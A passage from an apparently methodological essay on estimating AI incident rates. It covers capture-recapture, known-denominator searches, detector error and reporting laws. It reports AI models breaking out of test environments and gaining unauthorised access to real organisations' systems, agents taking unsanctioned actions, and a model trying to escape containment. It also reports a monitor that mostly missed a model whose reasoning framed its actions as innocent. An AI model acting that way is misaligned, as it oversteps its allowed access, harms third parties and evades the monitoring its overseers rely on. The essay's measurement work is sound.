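The true overlap could lie outside this range, because the totals come from different months and the combined count omits incidents from before 2016. Neither estimate is credible, and a modest uncertainty about the size of one database changes the estimate by a factor of four, so a researcher would have to count the matches directly.

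### Comparing a list with itself

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) combines 279,485 aviation accidents and other occurrences from 128 sources, mostly national investigators. Kolomiiets planned to compare the corpus with two worldwide compilations, from the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives and the Aviation Safety Network, and use capture-recapture to estimate how many events were missing from all three, but later dropped the estimate.

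By the time of publication, the collection had absorbed both compilations, which were the main source for about 20% of its occurrences. Comparing them would therefore have measured part of the collection against itself. If list 1 contains all of list 2, m equals n2 and the formula gives N = n1 no matter how many accidents went unrecorded, which would imply that list 1 has missed none.

Kolomiiets adds that a statistical model of the dependence between lists can't fix this. Such models can relax the assumption that separate lists are independent, but they can't make a collection independent of a list it contains. Anyone who merged the three AI databases and tested the result against the AIID would have the same problem.

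The aviation paper counts the occurrences shared by each pair of sources. The two global compilations share the most, 3,354. A similar table for AI databases would be useful even if nobody used it to estimate a total, because it would show how much each database adds to the others.

### What a third list adds

Statisticians usually call the method *multiple-systems estimation* when it uses three or more lists. A third list lets them estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other. For example, if AIAAIC's submissions to the AIID made the two databases overlap too much, a model could account for it.

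The model still needs an assumption about the incidents that appear in none of the databases. Suppose a third database holds 160 of the 400 newsworthy incidents, independently of the other two. In the table, 1 means a database has the incident and 0 means it doesn't.

| Database 1 | Database 2 | Database 3 | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
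| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown |

A common assumption is that any two lists are related in the same way among incidents on the third list as among the rest. Writing n110 for the number on databases 1 and 2 but not 3, and so on, this gives

n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011) = 30

The estimated total is 370 + 30 = 400 again. Each pair of databases also gives 400 when used alone. The estimates agree because all three databases depend on the news, so their agreement should not reassure an analyst.

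Researchers have argued over a similar problem in estimates of modern slavery. *Modern Slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) used overlapping lists from bodies such as the police and charities. The lists contained 2,744 potential victims in 2013, from which the paper estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000. Whitehead and colleagues later argued that the method was unreliable for this purpose. People in slavery are hard to find, and organisations that find them may refer cases to one another, so the lists may not be independent.

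Binette and Steorts (2022), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation for the Quantification of Modern Slavery*, tested the method on subsets of the data whose true size is known. For instance, one can treat everyone on one list as the whole population and check whether the other lists recover its size. A method that fails this test probably shouldn't be trusted with the full population.

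But passing this test doesn't show that the formula can estimate unreported incidents, because the test can only use incidents that somebody recorded. In the example above, database 3 holds 160 incidents. Of these, 120 are also in database 1, 80 are also in database 2 and 60 are in all three. The formula gives 120 × 80 / 60 = 160, which is exactly right, even though the same databases miss 9,600 incidents that never reached the news.

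*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2024) makes the general point that models with different assumptions about the unrecorded cases can fit the data equally well and give totals that differ by any amount. In the example, the true number on no list is 9,630, which is 321 times the estimate of 30. A model that multiplied the estimate by 321, or by any other factor, would fit the seven known counts just as well. The paper concludes that researchers who can't find a suitable assumption for a dataset shouldn't use it to estimate a total. This applies to the three AI databases because the assumption would have to describe incidents that never reach the news, and the databases contain no information about those.

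### Lists that don't depend on the news

Better lists would come from people who learn of incidents without reading about them. Insurance claims are one possible source. Suppose deepfake fraud hits 2,000 companies in a year, an insurer receives 400 claims and a news-based database records 100 of the cases. If the lists are independent, they should share 20 cases, and the formula gives 400 × 100 / 20 = 2,000.

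Insurance claims and news stories might well not be independent. A large loss is more likely to lead to both. If that doubled the overlap to 40, the estimate would fall to 1,000. But a company whose insurer pays promptly may see no reason to sue, and without a lawsuit the press may never hear of the case. If that cut the overlap to 10, the estimate would rise to 4,000.

A survey of randomly chosen users would be better in principle. If everyone who had been harmed were equally likely to be included, the survey would satisfy the fourth assumption even if the database was highly selective. But respondents may not know that AI harmed them, and matching their answers to news stories would require details that many would rather not give. There would also be almost no matches for very common harms. If the AIID contains six of 4 million harmful conversations, a survey that found 1,000 such conversations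 would have about a 0.15% chance of including one of the six. For those harms, the survey's own results would be far more informative than its overlap with the AIID.

Social media users can post about incidents without going through a journalist, including incidents too small for a newspaper, but they still have to notice the behaviour and find it worth sharing. For their study of scheming, Shaffer Shane and colleagues started with 895 reports on X and merged those that seemed to describe the same incident. Journalists also look for stories on social media, which would create overlap between posts and news reports.

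Company logs could include incidents that users never noticed, but only if the company could detect them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't analyse developers' internal incident records. Li and colleagues mention that the research organisation MITRE is developing a confidential incident repository, which might eventually provide another list. A company or MITRE could match its records against the AIID privately, as a regulator with a confidential list could. For capture-recapture, it would need to release only the size of its own list and the number of incidents on both lists.

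## Rates from searches with a known number of cases examined

Weighting, bounds and capture-recapture all use recorded incidents to estimate the unrecorded ones. Someone who holds complete logs can instead choose a set of cases, examine every one, and count how many contain an incident. This also gives the number of cases without an incident, which no incident database records.

In the two-child problem, a search with a known number of cases examined is like asking every two-child family in a town whether it has at least one boy. Each family answers yes or no, so nobody chooses what to mention. If 300 of 400 families say yes, 75% have at least one boy. Calculating that percentage requires counting the 100 families who said no.

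For AI, such a search gives the exposure E as a count. It also replaces p, which depends on victims, companies and journalists, with the search's *sensitivity*, the probability that it detects an incident among the cases examined. Sensitivity may still be low, but a researcher can test it by planting known incidents among the cases and counting how many the search finds.

### Anthropic's review of its test runs

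In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then checked its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs (single attempts by a model at a test exercise) in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

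That is about 4.3 affected runs, or 2.1 incidents, per 100,000 runs. Four of the six affected runs were repeats of one exercise, so the data are closer to three independent events than to six. The 95% interval for three incidents is 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs. If all six runs were independent, the interval for affected runs would be 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000.

Without Anthropic's search, these incidents would have failed at the detection filter, and an incident database would probably have had no record of them. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Another company's disclosure prompted the search, but this doesn't bias the rate, because Anthropic reviewed the runs in its chosen set whether or not anything had gone wrong.

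The set was incomplete, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, explains that the July review had missed some transcripts (the logs of what a model did) from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an outside review. They contained a fourth incident, a single run from January, bringing the total to seven runs. The first search missed this incident because it had never examined these transcripts, not because of low sensitivity.

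Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

| Search | Affected runs | Cases examined | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July review | 6 | 141,006 | 4.3 |
| With the missed set, if it held 1,000 runs | 7 | 142,006 | 4.9 |
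| With the missed set, if it held 100,000 runs | 7 | 241,006 | 2.9 |
| Wider scan, second stage only | 7 | 9.2 million | 0.08 |
| Wider scan, everything | 7 | 481 million | 0.0015 |

Adding the missed set changed both the numerator and the denominator, so the rate could have risen or fallen, while the wider scan changed only the denominator. Between the first row and the last, the rate fell almost 3,000-fold, even though Anthropic had found one more incident and the models were no safer. The last two rows also mix units, because some of the transcripts are logs of subagents, the helpers that a model starts to do part of a task, so one run can leave several transcripts.

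If the wider scan would have caught every severe incident, finding no new ones means that the rate among the transcripts it added is probably below one in 100 million. But its sensitivity is uncertain. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test, because a scan that caught only half of all incidents would find all four 6% of the time. The people who designed the scan also knew about those four incidents when they designed it.

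A search by a language model can miss an incident. Anthropic also tested whether one of its regular monitors would have caught the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. Sensitivity can therefore be lowest when the model has an innocent explanation for its actions. The wider scan did find this incident, but it may have missed similar ones.

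### Why these rates don't apply to ordinary use

All seven runs were exercises in which the model had to break into a target. The same outside partner built all the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. An ordinary conversation, such as one about a recipe, has none of these features, and it isn't clear that a run and a conversation are comparable units.

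Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but the searches didn't test it. Anthropic says the 481 million transcripts came from its red team (staff who try to make models misbehave), evaluations, training environments and similar sources, and doesn't mention customers' conversations.

The rate depends heavily on the conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. That percentage of runs is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's July review.

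| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained access. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind.

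Anthropic later built a simulation of one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These rates describe the models in that simulated situation. Getting a rate for ordinary use would require searching a random sample of ordinary use, or measuring the rate in each kind of situation and knowing how common each kind is.

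Even when a search finds no incidents, we need to know how many cases were examined to put an upper limit on the rate. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, announced in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but it didn't say how many runs it had scanned. As a rule of thumb, if n independent cases contain no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. That limit would be about 0.3% for 1,000 runs and 0.003% for 100,000.

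### Tens of thousands of cases

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 26 September 2026, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This is consistent with Anthropic's total of four because the larger figure uses a much broader definition, which covers any step by a model that outside evaluators would consider problematic, whether in tests or in the real world. It includes failed attempts, and some cases came from exercises in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm in the real world, and many would presumably fail the AIID's test, which requires harm or a credible near miss.

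The story gives only a rough idea of the denominator. Mills's sources said that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage can produce tens of thousands of cases. Twenty thousand cases would be 10% of 200,000 runs but 0.004% of 481 million transcripts. Mills also cites a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its isolated environment in 1.5% of runs. That figure has a denominator, but Anthropic had designed the task so that the model couldn't complete it without escaping.

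Ten days before the Axios story, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had observed over the previous six months. OpenAI chose which cases to write up, so the number of reports, like the number of AIID records, is not an estimate of how often its models misbehave.

Even after careful searches, selection can return when companies decide whether to publish. Suppose ten companies each search a million runs, and only those with reassuring results publish them. Every published rate would be correct, but their average would be too low for the ten companies as a whole. If companies announced each search before anyone knew the result, readers could see which results were missing, much as they can with registered medical trials.

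### When the detector makes mistakes

Anthropic was able to have people read every transcript that seemed to contain an incident. This is impossible when a search flags hundreds of thousands of people, so false alarms can make up much of the total.

The earlier estimate of 4 million harmful conversations relied on OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports this figure from usage data, so it doesn't depend on a journalist or a relative noticing a case. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but this estimate has a different denominator and a broader definition.

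Suppose an automated detector flags a share *a* of users. Let *t* be the true share with such conversations, Se the sensitivity, and Sp the *specificity*, which is the chance that the detector correctly leaves other users unflagged. Then

a = t × Se + (1 − t) × (1 − Sp)

and therefore

t = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, an observed share of 0.15% implies a true share of about 0.06%. Among a million users, about 626 would have such conversations, and the detector would flag 501 of them. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,374 users, or 999 people, so two-thirds of the 1,500 flagged users would be false alarms.

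The result is very sensitive to small changes in specificity.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if the detector flags 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.19% |
| 80% | 99.95% | 0.13% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 99.85% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms account for the whole 0.15%. Adding users wouldn't help, because false alarms would grow in proportion. A detector that checks individual messages also has many chances to be wrong about each person. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and someone sends 50 harmless messages a week, it has about a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging that person in any week.

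These error rates are hypothetical. OpenAI doesn't publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the 0.15% for false alarms. If it did, no further correction is needed. The company says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. It calls the figure an initial estimate that may change materially. If the true share were 0.06%, the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations would fall to about 1.7 million.

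Human checks could narrow the uncertainty. In the example, clinicians who read the conversations of 300 randomly chosen flagged users would find about 100 real cases, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Estimating how many cases the detector misses is much harder, because only one unflagged user in 8,000 would be a missed case, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain about one. Planted test conversations would take less work, but they might be easier to detect than real cases.

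Even if the 0.15% were measured perfectly, it would describe only exposure. Estimating a harm rate would also require the share of bad replies in normal use. OpenAI reports that a new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations, up from 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Clinicians who graded replies on mental health topics agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so any such rate would depend partly on who graded the replies.

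### Crashes per mile

Automated driving comes closest to having a known numerator and denominator in everyday use. Mengesha and colleagues calculated a rate of 5.4 reported crashes per million miles for 2025, which is about 2.6 times the human rate of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

That comparison treats police reports as a complete count of human crashes. Many drivers who scrape a bumper never call the police, while a company may have to report the same scrape. Dividing the human rate by the share of human crashes that police record adjusts for this. The shares below are hypothetical.

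| Share of human crashes that police record | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 3.5 |
| 39% | 5.4 |
| 20% | 10.5 |

The two rates are equal if police record 39% of human crashes. If they record a smaller share, people crash more often than automated vehicles. Using a single share for all crashes is too crude, because police are much more likely to hear about a crash that injures someone than one that only dents a car. A better adjustment would use a separate share for each level of severity and apply the same minimum severity to both groups.

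One could instead compare only crashes that almost always reach the authorities, such as fatal ones. Under-reporting would then hardly matter, but fatal crashes are rare, so a reliable comparison needs many more miles of driving. The comparison should also cover similar roads, since crash rates may differ between city streets and motorways.

The adjustment is small when reporting is nearly complete. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Dividing the reported count by 0.91 raises it by only about 10%. At least ten systems besides the main one contributed reports, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports. AI incidents may also need several reporting channels, because a developer, the business using its model and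 the person harmed can each know different things.

### What the new reporting laws add

A legal duty to report could raise p for the incidents it covers, but AI laws cover few incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main rules as follows.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Public disclosure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | No |
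| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |

Santoro wrote in April 2026 that the EU AI Act's reporting provisions would take effect in August. Reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, while those on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Wei and Heim explain that a 2023 Chinese regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, which is not the same as reporting harm.

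California officials said that the Hugging Face incident, which set off Anthropic's review, didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the most severe the company had seen, according to Mills. A year with no reports in California could therefore still include events as serious as this one.

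If everyone reported every event above a clear threshold, the count of those events would be complete, and a reader would know what it left out. But companies can report only the incidents they know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin when a company knows of an incident, and that finding out can be very expensive. Even Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January.

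Counts of mandatory reports can therefore make careful companies look dangerous. Suppose companies A and B each have a million runs a year, 20 of which contain a reportable incident. A examines 900,000 runs and finds 18 incidents, while B examines 100,000 and finds two. A would report nine times as many incidents as B. Anyone who also knew how many runs each company had examined could calculate that both had the same rate, 2 per 100,000.

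Mengesha and colleagues, GovAI and Santoro don't mention a duty to report exposure alongside incidents when they describe these laws. The EU does require providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release. That might produce usable denominators, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the rules don't specify a method of analysis.

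GovAI recommends seven changes to the reporting rules. They include covering near misses, covering incidents during training, testing and internal use, and specifying what data developers must preserve. These changes would cover cases like Anthropic's and make later searches easier. But none of the seven would have companies report how many runs or conversations they examined, so regulators would get better counts of incidents and still lack the totals needed to calculate rates.

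### Asking people directly

Company logs can't reveal every harm. A log may record that a chatbot gave financial advice, but not that the user followed it and lost money. Someone who pays a scammer after hearing a cloned voice may have had no dealings with the company whose software made the clone. Researchers can look for such harms by surveying a random sample of people, including those who have nothing to report.

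A survey can also ask how often each person used AI or encountered the relevant risk, so that the numerator and denominator come from the same people. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data with survey figures on scam exposure to estimate the number of people whom voice-clone fraud could reach.

The sample has to be random, and most of the people in it have to answer. An open invitation to describe bad experiences with AI would have the same weakness as vos Savant's survey.

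Surveys work best for fairly common harms. If 1% of adults had lost money to voice-clone fraud in the past year, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 100 of them, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. If the sample included no victims, the rule of thumb would give an upper limit of 0.03%, which still allows for about 76,000 victims among some 255 million American adults.

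Mistaken yes answers inflate a survey's estimate, just as false alarms inflate a detector's count. People may blame AI for an ordinary scam, or remember something from three years ago as more recent. If the true share is 0.1% and 1% of unaffected people mistakenly say yes, the survey will give about 1.1%, or 11 times the true share. Follow-up interviews with those who say yes can remove many of these errors, and they are affordable because only about 110 people in a sample of 10,000 would need one.

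Surveys also miss people who have died and people who don't know that AI harmed them, such as many rejected job applicants. To study those rejections, a researcher would have to randomly sample decisions from employers' files and check how each was made.
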